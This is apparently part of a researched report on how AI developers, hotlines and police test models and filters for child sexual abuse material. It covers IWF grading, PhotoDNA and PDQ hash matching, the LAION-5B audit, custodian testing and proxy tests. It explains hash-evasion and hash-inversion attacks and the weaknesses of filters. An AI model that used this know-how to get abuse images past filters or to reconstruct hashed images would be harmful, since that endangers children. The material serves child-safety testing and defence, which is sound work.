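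This caution would affect any AI test that used the IWF's decisions as the correct answers. Pictures of older teenagers would probably be underrepresented among the confirmed images, and some would be among those the IWF had set aside. A model might therefore score well on the IWF's images but still often fail to recognise abuse of sixteen-year-olds.

If the image is criminal, the analyst grades it by the categories that English courts use for sentencing. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal. Category B covers other sexual activity, and category C covers the remaining indecent images. The most important decision is whether an image falls in category C or is lawful.

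Analysts used to apply this boundary so strictly that they took no action on some images they thought were criminal. The IWF responded by relaxing its own restrictions on what counted as category C, while staying within the criminal law. Hedley and colleagues considered it worse to wrongly leave an image online than to wrongly remove one, because a website owner can appeal against a removal but nobody can challenge a decision to leave an image up.

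Quality assurance staff then review the analyst's work. In 2022 they were likely to look at every decision, and they intervened in 8% to 10% of cases, mostly over technical errors. An error rate like this would matter when testing a very accurate classifier, because some of its apparent mistakes might be mistakes in the labels. The inspectors also found that experienced staff could reasonably disagree about an image.

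After the image is graded, the IWF computes its hash and adds its web address to a list that member companies use to block access until the host removes the image. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025. If the host is in Britain, the IWF contacts the company and the police. If the host is abroad, the IWF works where it can with that country's hotline or police. INHOPE members share reports through a database called ICCAM, which Interpol also uses. In 2024 the database received 2,497,438 web addresses with suspected CSAM, and members found nearly 1,635,000 items they believed showed child sexual abuse.

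According to the IWF's *Hotline assessment overview*, IWF assessors also grade files that the police already have, from the government's Child Abuse Image Database. The results help the police and add to the hash list. These files matter for AI testing because they include images from investigations that may never have appeared on a public website.

Each day, files move one way from analysts' workstations to secure systems on separate networks, so a workstation holds little that an analyst or an intruder could take. The IWF then deletes the images within two years.

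Deleting a file does not always end possession. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person no longer possesses a deleted image if they cannot retrieve it, and that the jury must decide whether the image was beyond their control. A developer whose model unexpectedly produced CSAM would therefore have to remove it from backups as well as from the test log.

### Security and inspection

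IWF quality officers take daily samples of analysts' work, and outside experts inspect the hotline every two years, according to the IWF's *Audits and inspections*. The inspections of November 2019 and November 2022 were three years apart, however. The 2022 team consisted of Hedley plus a cybersecurity adviser, a clinical psychologist and a police specialist in the national image database. They watched staff at work and followed three public reports through the system, all of which led to actionable CSAM.

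The 2019 inspectors thought the organisation efficient and its staff highly skilled, but they found several weaknesses in its controls:

- Quality assurance staff sat in the same room as the analysts whose work they checked, which the inspectors thought might make them too "cosy". They found that the IWF was guarding against this effectively.
- The compliance manager's job description did not make it clear enough that she must not audit her own work.
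- It was unclear how far internal audits went beyond checking that the IWF met a single information security standard.
- The board needed to satisfy itself that someone was auditing the use of the government database, as Home Office rules require.

By 2022 the IWF had appointed a chief technology officer and made it harder to copy data from workstations. The network that held the images had no logical connection to outside networks. The inspectors concluded that individual analysts now posed only a limited risk of data loss, and that the IWF was in a "good baseline state" of cybersecurity. The IWF was still planning stronger barriers between its networks and tighter control of user accounts. The inspectors reminded the board that the images cannot leave the site, which may limit the outside security services the IWF can use.

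Neither inspection report mentions a leak or an analyst misusing images. This is reassuring, but the inspectors put their more detailed findings on security and welfare in separate reports for the IWF. Both reports also cover the same well-funded hotline. An organisation with only a few staff could have the same legal permission and much weaker controls.

The IWF has made mistakes about what to block. In December 2008 it added to its blocklist a Wikipedia article that showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the page, and their filters also prevented many British users from editing Wikipedia. The IWF reversed its decision four days later, although it still thought the picture was potentially illegal.

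The IWF received 55 complaints between January 2018 and early October 2019, nearly all about blocking, and upheld none. Hedley and colleagues examined some of the complaints and agreed with the outcomes. In some cases the internet provider had blocked more than the IWF asked it to.

### Effects on the people who look

The IWF received 41,877 reports in 2011, 361,062 in 2021 and more still in 2025. The Security Institute's *Standing with the IWF* describes a team of 27 reviewing thousands of images a day. If 27 people had shared the 2025 reports equally, each would have assessed about 70 per working day, and a single report can contain many images.

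The IWF assesses applicants' psychological suitability before hiring them as analysts, and gives new analysts a long induction. One-to-one counselling is compulsory, and an independent clinical psychologist assesses each analyst every year. Managers also watch for changes in behaviour. During the pandemic, the IWF kept the hotline team in the office and sent everyone else home, which reduced the analysts' risk of infection and meant they didn't have to open abuse images at home. Some staff have stayed for more than a decade.

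Limiting analysts' exposure is harder because an analyst following a link cannot know what it leads to. The IWF intended to introduce new analysts gradually to the worst material, but the 2019 inspectors watched a probationary analyst who often encountered category A images. In a recognition test of an AI model, the images already have grades, so the organiser could decide what each person sees or arrange for nobody to look at them. In a generation test, nobody knows how bad an output will be until a person or software has examined it.

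The psychologists who inspected the IWF called its welfare arrangements "exemplary" in 2019 and "excellent" in 2022. The 2019 team added that such arrangements were absolutely necessary for this work. Neither inspection report gives rates of sickness, resignation or psychological injury, so outsiders have to rely on the inspectors' judgement.

Forensic Focus' *Protecting Those Who Protect Children* quotes an inspection of police investigators, which found that officers and staff were not trained to recognise signs of distress and might attribute changes in their own behaviour to something else. Some avoided asking for help because they feared that managers would judge them unsuitable and take them off work they cared about.

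Compulsory counselling partly solves this problem, since people get it without having to say they are struggling. But the IWF's psychologist tells senior managers about any concerns over a person's ability to do the job, so an analyst who wants to stay might still hide something at the yearly assessment.

Kale and colleagues cite studies of psychological harm among content moderators, police officers and people who label data for AI companies. They treat the effects of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers as an open problem. Studying them would require the cooperation of AI companies and red-teaming firms, which may have little incentive to help. Blurring images and automating more of the testing would reduce exposure. But text-to-image models can respond unpredictably to unusual prompts, so Kale and colleagues think human testers are still necessary.

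### What the permission excludes

The table gives Kale and colleagues' summary of what different groups may do, mainly in the United States. "Rarely" marks activities that are generally unlawful but may be possible in limited cases.

| Activity | General public | AI developers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
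| Train software on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

They add that hotlines, the organisations that know most about CSAM, cannot directly assess whether a generative model can produce it. The police can do so lawfully, but may lack the money or the technical expertise.

For NCMEC, this follows fairly directly from the limits on its immunity. Producing new abuse images is not part of running the CyberTipline or identifying victims, and the immunity does not cover acts for an unrelated purpose. NCMEC could argue that a safer model would eventually mean fewer reports and fewer victims, but a court that accepted this would extend the immunity to almost anything NCMEC did with good intentions, and Congress clearly meant it to be narrower.

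English law is less certain here. Section 46 covers "making" an image, so its wording does not rule out the IWF testing whether a model can generate one. The IWF would have to prove that generating the image was necessary to prevent crime, and a court might ask why a lawful substitute would not have been enough. The prosecutors' memorandum also assumes that anyone who makes an image for a proper purpose intends it to lead to a report to the authorities, but an image made in a red-team test gives the police nobody to investigate.

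Hotlines are also limited in what they can share. NCMEC may give platforms hashes and other identifiers from CyberTipline reports, solely to help them stop online child sexual exploitation, but section 2258C excludes the images themselves. The IWF may show images to authorised industry staff during training, and attending will usually count as a legitimate reason for viewing the images. Kale and colleagues say that hotlines can give secure, limited access to organisations building technology to detect or prevent CSAM.

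Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to create a secure route for vetted institutions to evaluate models for this capability. They accept that this route would need careful rules to prevent misuse, leaks and harm to the people exposed to the material.

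## Hash matching without holding the images

A developer can check its files for known CSAM without looking at them or keeping a collection of abuse images for comparison. Hotlines keep the images they have confirmed and share only the hashes, which are numbers computed from the images. The developer computes hashes of its own files in the same way and looks for matches.

A cryptographic hash can match only exact copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different code. Most pictures that circulate online change slightly each time someone saves or resizes them, so platforms mainly use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after such changes.

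### A worked example

The difference hash, one simple hashing method, shrinks a photograph to a grid nine squares wide and eight high and removes the colour. This leaves 72 brightness values between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The software then compares each square with its neighbour on the right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it is not. Each row of nine squares allows eight comparisons, so the eight rows give a 64-bit hash.

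The table shows one row of the grid for the original and for a copy that somebody has brightened and saved again.

| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 210, 205, 198, 120, 64, 131, 190, 201, 207 | 11110000 |
| Copy | 224, 218, 213, 136, 80, 146, 204, 213, 212 | 11110001 |

Every square in the copy is lighter, but only the last comparison gives a different result. Suppose two more comparisons change in the other seven rows, so the hashes differ in three of 64 bits. The normalised Hamming distance is the fraction of bits that differ, here 3/64, or about 0.05. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) defines it as δ(x, y) = (1/k) Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|, where k is the number of bits and hᵢ is the bit in position i.

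The software also needs a threshold. If it counts ten or fewer differing bits as a match, it will recognise the copy of the lighthouse. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits, and the chance of their differing in ten or fewer would be about one in 100 million. But a platform compares each upload with the whole list. With three million hashes on the list, an innocent picture would have about a 3% chance of matching at least one, which is far too high for a service that receives millions of pictures a day.

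Longer hashes largely solve this problem. With 256 bits and a threshold in the same proportion, the chance of a false match in each comparison falls below one in a billion billion billion. False matches are more common in practice than this arithmetic suggests, because it treats the bits as random, while many real photographs share features such as a plain background or a face in the middle.

### PhotoDNA

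Microsoft announced PhotoDNA, the best-known hash for this purpose, in 2009. Like the toy example, it first shrinks the picture and removes the colour. It then records how strongly the brightness changes in different directions within each part of the picture, whereas the toy example records only which of two squares is brighter. Each result is a number from 0 to 255. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) gives the length of the hash as 1,152 bits, which is enough for 144 such numbers. To compare two hashes, the software measures how far apart the corresponding numbers are, instead of counting the bits that differ.

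PhotoDNA is proprietary, but someone leaked the software and outsiders have studied it. Microsoft offers it through its cloud service, and NCMEC uses it for the CyberTipline. Meta released PDQ, which produces a 256-bit hash, as open source in 2019. PDQ is convenient for testing because any developer can run it on their own pictures without asking permission.

PhotoDNA and PDQ hashes cannot be compared with each other, and a developer cannot convert one into the other. If a better method appears, the list-makers have to recompute every entry from the images, which only they and the police may keep.

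### Who makes the lists and who may use them

NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection compile hash lists, and police forces keep their own. The IWF adds an image to its list only after an analyst has graded it as criminal, so the list reflects UK law and the hotline's caution about older teenagers. A drawing that is a prohibited image in England may be lawful elsewhere, so a company using several lists needs to know which definition each organisation applied.

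Some lists contain hashes of images that no analyst has seen. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual pictures of themselves taken before they turned eighteen. The person's device computes a PDQ hash and sends only the hash to NCMEC, which makes it available to participating platforms for matching. According to Hawkes and colleagues, the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023. This spares the person reporting from having to show the picture to a stranger. But if someone submits the hash of an innocent picture, nobody at NCMEC can tell from the hash.

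Ofcom's *draft consolidated version of u2u code* proposes a sensible way to handle this problem for intimate images shared without consent. A service should review the first piece of content that matches an unverified hash, and may remove later matches without review if it has enough confidence in the technology. If it finds that an entry in its hash database is wrong, it should take steps to have the entry removed. To conclude that an entry is wrong, the service needs an exact match with an innocent picture or some other evidence, because a near match may be the fault of the matching.

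Companies usually get hash lists by agreement with the organization that compiles them. The IWF supplies its list to member companies and offers *Image Intercept*, a matching tool for small businesses. In the United States, NCMEC may share hashes from CyberTipline reports only to help platforms stop child sexual exploitation online, and screening training data seems to fit that purpose. A university researcher who runs no platform has a weaker claim to the list and may have to use a matching service run by someone else.

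Those who compile hash lists have good reason to be careful about who receives them, because anyone who could privately check images against a list would learn which ones platforms can recognise.

### The LAION-5B study

The best-known test of this kind examined LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion image links and captions that the German nonprofit LAION compiled from the public web. Developers trained image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. The dataset does not contain the images, so anyone training on it has to download them from the links.

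David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He selected candidates using LAION's existing scores for how likely each entry was to be sexually explicit, then checked them mainly with PhotoDNA. He also compared the embeddings that came with the dataset to find pictures that resembled the matches. This comparison could find images that weren't on any list, but it could not establish what they showed.

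The researchers did not view abuse images themselves. They reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, whose staff could lawfully view the images and confirmed them as CSAM where possible. Thiel found 3,226 entries he suspected were CSAM, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

About one in every 1.8 million entries was suspected CSAM, so a sample of ordinary size would not have revealed the problem. Thiel considered the count too low because many links no longer worked, the hash lists were incomplete and LAION's scores missed some explicit pictures. He concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal images. A developer could have held CSAM for years without knowing it, and would have had to act once it learned of the study.

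LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of links and hashes from the IWF, the Canadian Centre and Stanford. The removed links included the 1,008 confirmed ones. The matching could remove only images that somebody had already identified. LAION could not recall copies of the old dataset that others had downloaded, or change models that developers had already trained on it.

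The study is strong evidence about the dataset but much weaker about those models. Finding an abuse image among billions does not show how much a model learned from it, and a model trained without any such images could still produce them by combining things it learned separately.

### Where matching fails

Hash matching depends on abusers sharing the same images repeatedly. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a Stanford Law School podcast recorded in early 2024, Thiel explained that platforms had built their defences around recirculated material, to which abusers added new images fairly slowly. Generative AI changed this, and he described thousands of new images appearing every day. A newly generated image matches nothing until someone finds it, an analyst confirms it and a list-maker adds its hash. By then its creator may have made hundreds more. Hash matching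 also misses new photographs of real abuse, which are often the images police most urgently need to find.

False matches are a smaller problem, but they can have serious consequences for the person whose picture is flagged. Any service has to choose between finding more copies and flagging fewer innocent pictures. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives ten million pictures a day, 60 of which are copies of listed images. A strict threshold finds 50 of the copies and flags ten innocent pictures. A looser one finds 55 copies but flags 100 innocent pictures. The looser threshold raises recall (the share of copies found) from 83% to 92%, but lowers precision (the share of flags that are correct) from 83% to 35%.

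In its draft rule on intimate images, Ofcom asks services to consider how common the illegal content is, what share of matches are false and how well their checks catch the mistakes. Services should record how they weighed these factors and review the decision at least every six months. A developer could usefully do the same for a filter that screens pictures before they reach a model. Researchers have altered harmless pictures to match a chosen hash, so even a very close match does not prove what a picture shows.

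The hashes may also reveal something about the images. Microsoft initially said that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, and Take It Down gives its users a similar assurance. Hawkes and colleagues tested the claim with photographs of celebrities. They trained an image-generating network on 1,000 photographs paired with their hashes, then gave it the hashes of other photographs. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. They tested four kinds of hash, and the reconstructions often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, along with some of the background. The researchers judged that PhotoDNA gave the best results, perhaps because its hashes are the longest.

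The celebrity photographs were all portraits, and the network had learned what portraits look like, so some of the realism came from its training and not from the hash. Reconstructing an arbitrary photograph would be harder. Even so, someone who already knows a victim could recognize them from a rough likeness. The researchers recommend treating hashes almost as carefully as the original images and using cryptographic methods that compare hashes without revealing them.

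This result also raises the question of whether the English rule on data that a computer can convert into an image covers hashes. A court would probably say no, because the reconstruction is partly guesswork and a hash omits most of the picture. But it is harder to argue that a hash is just a meaningless number than it was when companies first agreed to share the lists.

### What a red team can check

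Training data is the most valuable data to check, and developers should check it before training begins. If a file matches, the developer can remove it, report it and look more closely at the website it came from. Developers should also check data they add later, such as images for adapting a finished model or files uploaded by users. If nothing matches, the developer knows only that the check found no listed images.

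A red team can also test an input filter without using any illegal material. It takes a harmless picture, such as the lighthouse, adds its hash to a test copy of the list and uploads the picture to the product. The filter should block it before the model receives it. The team can repeat the test with resized and recompressed copies, and in every part of the product that accepts pictures. It should also upload harmless pictures that are not on the list, to see whether the filter wrongly blocks them. Antivirus companies have long used a similar test, with a harmless standard file that their programs deliberately flag as a virus.

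Failures in this kind of test often have simple causes. The company may have forgotten to connect the filter to a new feature, or the hash list may be months out of date. The test can also show whether an alert reaches the right employee and whether the company keeps the record it would need for a report. The team has to mark the alerts as tests, or it may send NCMEC a report about a harmless test image.

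Developers can also compare a model's outputs with the hash lists. A match would suggest that the model had reproduced a training image almost exactly. But most abusive output would be new and match nothing, so finding no matches would be only slightly reassuring.

None of these tests shows how a model behaves once an image has passed the filter. A model might recognise an unlisted abuse photograph and refuse to discuss it, or it might describe it in detail and offer to edit it. The lighthouse picture cannot show which the model would do, because the model has no reason to refuse it. Lists of image hashes also do not help with sound recordings or with conversations in which an adult threatens a child. Someone with permission to hold real abuse images has to run the model on them to learn how it responds.

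### Ofcom's November 2026 rules

In its first codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, published in December 2024, Ofcom expected high-risk services, including small file-hosting companies, to use hash matching for CSAM (SCL, *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*). Some services introduced perceptual hash matching only after Ofcom began enforcement action against file-sharing companies.

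On November 16, 2026, the government laid stronger rules before Parliament. They consist of amendments to four existing codes and a new code on detecting unknown content, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister's statement to Parliament, sets out the main recommendations on CSAM:

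- Services should use hash matching to find known images, and this now extends to pornography sites where users share content.
- Relevant services should also use technology that detects CSAM nobody has previously identified.
- Services should ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures will take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects this to happen in February 2027.

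The codes recommend hash matching as a way for a service to meet its legal duties, though the government's press release, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), presents it as compulsory. A service may use another method if it can show that the method works, but few companies are likely to take that risk when Ofcom has already told them what it will accept.

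The duty to look for unknown CSAM is narrower than the announcement suggests. Martin reports that it applies to large platforms and only to content users share publicly. Ofcom said it had no power under the Act to regulate people's devices, so it did not require software that scans pictures on a phone before the user encrypts and sends them. A separate power lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited tools to find CSAM, even in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for these tools came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not yet announced that any tool meets them.

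Ofcom's 2025 proposals went further and would also have covered fraud. In *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, a lawyer's critique of the proposals, Smith (2025) complained that they told companies how to assess detection software but set no concrete limits on how it should operate. He argued that rules affecting freedom of expression need more certainty. Ofcom later dropped automatic fraud detection, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images.

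The rules may not help much with AI models themselves. Murray says the Act's duties apply to search services and to services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it may therefore fall outside these codes, although they would cover a website where people post the picture.

The rule on unknown images will still increase the demand for testing on real CSAM. A platform can use a harmless picture to test its hash matching, but not to test software that has to recognise new abuse images.

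## Tests run by the custodians of the material

In custodian testing, a developer gives its software to a police force or hotline that already holds abuse images lawfully. The holder's staff run the software on the images and send back only the scores, such as the share of abuse images it recognised and the share of innocent pictures it wrongly flagged, so the developer never receives the images. This works because the law restricts who may have the images but generally not who may have the software. Police forces and their research partners developed this method for tools that sort seized files, which are much smaller than current AI models and usually much less secret.

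### An American test of face recognition

In October 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, invited companies and universities to enter CHEXIA-FACE, a test that would measure how well their programs recognised faces in child exploitation images. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored the work because investigators wanted to identify victims and suspects in seized files. Entry was free and open worldwide. NIST (2015) called the test a "sequestered evaluation", meaning that developers submit their programs to be run on the images but do not get access to the images themselves.

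*CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes the procedure. Each developer sent NIST a compiled program, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and kept the source code. The developer first ran validation checks on its own copy and emailed the results, and NIST repeated the checks to confirm that the results matched. These checks matter more than usual in a custodian test, because the developer cannot come in and repair a program that crashes on an abuse image.

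NIST employees would then run the program on up to four tasks: finding faces in a picture, deciding whether two samples showed the same person, searching for a person among up to about 100,000 others, and sorting pictures by who was in them. Each developer received a score card showing its own accuracy and speed next to the results of unnamed competitors. The timetable had three rounds, with results due about a month after the deadline in each of the first two. NIST planned to publish a report at the end of 2016.

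The plan left the number of images "TBD" but described their content. Most were taken inside homes, and the children ranged from infants to adolescents. Some were ordinary family photographs, but the majority showed coercion, abuse or sexual activity. Grother and Ngan expected the faces to be difficult because of odd angles, uneven lighting, and hair or other people's bodies in the way, problems a developer could not have learned much about from passport photographs.

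A developer that can submit unlimited versions of its software may gradually fit it to the test images using only the scores. NIST capped the number of entries, allowing six over the three rounds for the main recognition tasks. It also declined to run each program at many different settings, to limit how far developers could train on the test data.

Developers had to trust NIST as well. In its agreement with participants, NIST promised to use their software only for the evaluation and for correcting any errors in it. Developers encrypted the software before sending it, but it had to run on any number of machines without a licence check, so they had no technical way to prevent copying.

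The body that runs a test may not need to hold the images. Under the plan, the programs would run only on NIST's machines. But a NIST spokeswoman later said Homeland Security had kept the facial data from a child exploitation test and never transferred any of it to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. The researchers who had asked NIST about its data presumed she meant CHEXIA. If so, NIST probably ran the test at the department, providing the expertise while the department provided the legal authority.

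### Getting results out without the images

Australia built a permanent laboratory for this kind of work. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police opened it in July 2019 with $2.5 million in funding, according to Monash University's *Over-exposed* (2019). Its researchers use the Data Airlock, a system that the police and the university developed with the data-science arm of CSIRO, the national science agency.

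*The Data Airlock* (Rolan, Dalins and Wilson, 2022) describes a system with three zones. A researcher uploads code through a website in the public zone. After somebody has vetted the code, it runs on a powerful computer in the secure zone, using images from the restricted zone. Somebody then vets the results before the researcher can collect them from the website. The images in the restricted zone are encrypted, and staff have to be physically present to load data or maintain the software there.

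Both checks are necessary because a researcher could deliberately hide pieces of a picture in what looks like a table of scores, or carelessly leave in code that saves sample images for debugging. The Airlock provides standard software environments, so the vetters need to read only the researcher's own code, which is comparatively short. CSIRO says that people do this vetting by hand and the owners of the data stay in control throughout.

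The Home Office's *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab* (2023) describes a similar British police facility in London. The Metropolitan Police hosts it on a system with no connection to public networks or other police systems, and users must work at terminals in the same building. The laboratory holds a subset of the national Child Abuse Image Database, along with lawful "distraction data" that includes adult pornography bought from commercial suppliers. A company's staff may help install their product under police supervision but cannot access the database material. A police officer checks everything the product generates before it leaves the laboratory.

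The laboratory uses abuse images only if a product needs them to produce realistic results. Other products go to a separate cloud system.

The published results are mostly about speed. The Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* announced that police forces would get several new tools after "successful trials". Computer Weekly's *Home Office boosts tools to tackle online child abuse* reported that one tool helped officers grade up to 2,000 images an hour instead of 200, and another searched a terabyte of data in 30 minutes instead of 24 hours. These are large improvements for investigators, but the figures do not show how often the software put an image in the wrong category.

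### What the scores from Brazil and Poland show

Brazil's Federal Police helped produce a dataset of 2,138 images for testing detection software. In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) worked out how to describe the dataset to researchers who may never see it. They chose existing programs that estimate features such as the number of faces in a picture, the people's ages, the kind of room and the brightness. A police expert handled all the images and randomly checked the programs' output. Only charts and totals for groups of images left the police servers.

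The researchers also withheld each picture's embeddings, or "dense features", because somebody might use them to generate new abuse images.

More than 170 of the images showed children whose faces were not visible, so software that estimates age from faces would miss them. Most of the children were white, although reports of abuse in Brazil most often concern black and brown girls. Police experts explained that most of the material seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad. A detector that did well on this dataset might do worse on images of Brazilian children.

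The dataset's creators counted 836 images as CSAM, including an image only if it showed a child under thirteen and at least one person who was fully nude or engaged in sexual activity. A score on these images is therefore weak evidence of how well a program recognises CSAM showing teenagers. A program that recognised all 836 could still miss up to one in 280 similar images, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for a tool that sorts files for a detective, but a chatbot with millions of users might need a much larger test.

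Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, used the dataset and a second police collection to test software that recognises types of room. Knowing the type of room helps investigators because most of this abuse happens indoors. The software compares a new picture with five labelled examples from each category and picks the closest category. The researchers developed it on public photographs, and a Federal Police agent collaborated on the final tests.

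| Task | Images available | Average accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the room in public photographs | 40,534 | 73.5% | 12.5% |
| Naming the room in police images | 374 | 63.4% | 16.7% |
| Sorting police images into six categories, including CSAM and adult pornography | 4,592 | 50.8% | 16.7% |
| Separating CSAM from other images in the dataset that Laranjeira and colleagues described | 2,138 | 65.4% | 50% |

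The software scored about ten percentage points lower on police images than on public photographs. The police had warned that the bedrooms in the public collection looked like pictures from a magazine. Coelho and colleagues call the results promising, which they are for recognising rooms, but 65.4% is a poor score for separating CSAM from everything else when random guessing would get 50%. The software also often mistook lawful pictures for abuse. It would be useful only alongside other tools.

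The police tests did not change the software's weights, so police forces could share it without fear that someone might recover abuse images from it. Coelho and colleagues say that the British government forbids training models on its national database because of this danger. Yet Roke's *The Vigil AI CAID Classifier* (2025) advertises a product trained on that database. The two statements conflict, unless the government has changed the rule or made an exception.

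A hotline can run such tests too. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes classifiers trained and tested on images from Poland's hotline, Dyżurnet. The researchers ran their programs remotely on an isolated server and saw only combined results. The hotline had collected 19,266 images, of which 7,688 had labels detailed enough for evaluation. The best classifier was right about whether an image was sexually explicit 90.17% of the time, compared with 64% for a program that called every image explicit.

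That figure covers only half of the problem, because a separate program would have to decide whether the person was a child. Boys also made up only about 3% of the people marked in the images, so a classifier could do badly on them with little effect on the overall score.

The researchers could view the lawful images but not the illegal ones, so they could not examine the abuse images their classifier had missed to work out why. They also had to assume that some of the labels were wrong. On public photographs, an early version of the classifier wrongly flagged people with food near their mouths and scenes with a bed. These results help explain the false alarms but not the misses, which are more dangerous.

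### Thorn's dependence on its partners

Thorn, an American nonprofit, develops its detection software under similar limits. Engineers normally improve a model by running it, looking at its mistakes, adjusting it and running it again, sometimes several times a day. Thorn's engineers have to wait for a partner to look at the mistakes for them.

David Rust-Smith, the senior engineer whom Mithani interviewed in 2025, called this coordination "probably one of the most unique challenges to this work" and said it makes Thorn rely heavily on good relationships with its partners. He did not say how long the waits are. He also said Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it were clearer which parts of the work are legally risky.

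Kale and colleagues, several of whom work at Thorn, still recommend that AI companies seek partnerships of this kind, so people with experience of the arrangement evidently think it is worth the delay. They suggest using secure, limited access to CSAM to develop models that resist later training on abuse images.

### Custodian tests of frontier models

Custodian testing is well suited to measuring how a multimodal model responds to known abuse images. The custodian could show the model several thousand graded images, each with an ordinary request such as "describe this picture", and count how often it refuses, raises a warning or complies.

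Scoring a chatbot's answers takes more work than scoring a classifier's output, which is only a category or a number. The chatbot might write a paragraph describing the abuse, perhaps with details that identify the child, and in some countries that paragraph could be illegal. The custodian would therefore have to grade the answers on its own premises and send the developer only totals, such as the percentage of requests the model complied with.

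The custodian must also decide which parts of the product to test. Many companies compare uploads with hash lists before a picture reaches the model. If the custodian tests the whole product with listed images, the hash filter may block nearly all of them, and the custodian will learn almost nothing about the model. Testing the model alone avoids this, but it leaves out other safeguards that protect real users. A thorough test would do both and include images not yet on any list.

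The main obstacle is getting the model and the images into the same place. NIST's machines in 2016 had 192 gigabytes of memory, and some had two graphics processors. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable current models, usually needs far more powerful hardware, and its weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets. The Data Airlock would not solve this, because Rolan and colleagues designed it to protect the images from the researchers and had no requirement to keep the models confidential. A frontier developer would also want its model protected from the custodian, or at least from anyone who might break into the custodian's computers.

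Sending the images to the developer's servers would keep the weights secret, but the custodian would be distributing CSAM, even if the developer deleted each image immediately after the test.

There are several possible ways round this, none of them easy:

- The developer could install locked servers in the custodian's building. This is probably the most practical option for a large company, though it would be expensive.
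- Special processors can isolate a program from the other software on a machine. Rolan and colleagues warned in 2022 that these could make data-science work ten or more times slower, and that somebody would still have to inspect the code.
- With homomorphic encryption, a computer can process data without decrypting it. In 2022 this was very slow and worked mainly with simplified models. A prosecutor might also argue that an encrypted abuse image is still an abuse image.
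- The custodian could run only the first part of the model, which turns a picture into numbers, and send the numbers to the developer. But these are the dense features that Laranjeira and colleagues refused to release.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by sending the custodian a smaller component, such as the classifier that screens uploads, which is less secret than the main model and may fit on one machine. Models with openly published weights are even easier to test, because a custodian with suitable hardware can download them without asking the developer.

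A custodian also needs a reason to help. The police in all these countries wanted better tools for their own investigations. The British laboratory processes its images only for law enforcement, and the Home Office says it cannot ask the people in them for consent, because many are unidentified and asking the others might harm an investigation. The case for using the images without consent is strong for software that could help rescue a child, but weaker for checking a company's chatbot. Police forces might also want the company to pay for such checks.

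Hotlines generally may not generate CSAM, and custodian testing does not give them or anyone else permission to do so. This also limits recognition tests, because a model that can edit pictures may respond to an abuse image by producing a new one. The custodian would have to switch off the model's image output before starting.

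## Tests that use lawful substitutes

A developer that cannot get a custodian to run its tests can run a proxy test, which uses lawful content in place of CSAM. The tester measures how the model handles the lawful content and infers how it would handle CSAM. Proxy tests are inexpensive, and the developer can repeat them for every new model. Their weakness is that researchers have rarely been able to check the inference.

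### Thorn's rule

The best-known proxy test for whether a model can generate CSAM comes from a footnote in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance the nonprofit wrote with AI companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. A developer can check separately whether the model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces pictures of children, without trying to generate CSAM.

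People often turn this into a firm rule that a model able to do both should be presumed able to combine them, and Mithani reports it in roughly that form. Thorn is more cautious, saying only that the results "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM, and only if the model is also good at combining things it learned separately. Developers can test that condition with harmless pairs of concepts.

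The reasoning behind the rule is sound but limited. Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a model's ability to combine two concepts depends on the product of its abilities to depict each one. If a model gets each concept right 30% of the time, the product is 9%, and if it gets each right 90% of the time, the product is 81%. A combination that testers rarely saw in one model may therefore be common in the next, even though neither ability is new.

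### Eyeglasses in place of nudity

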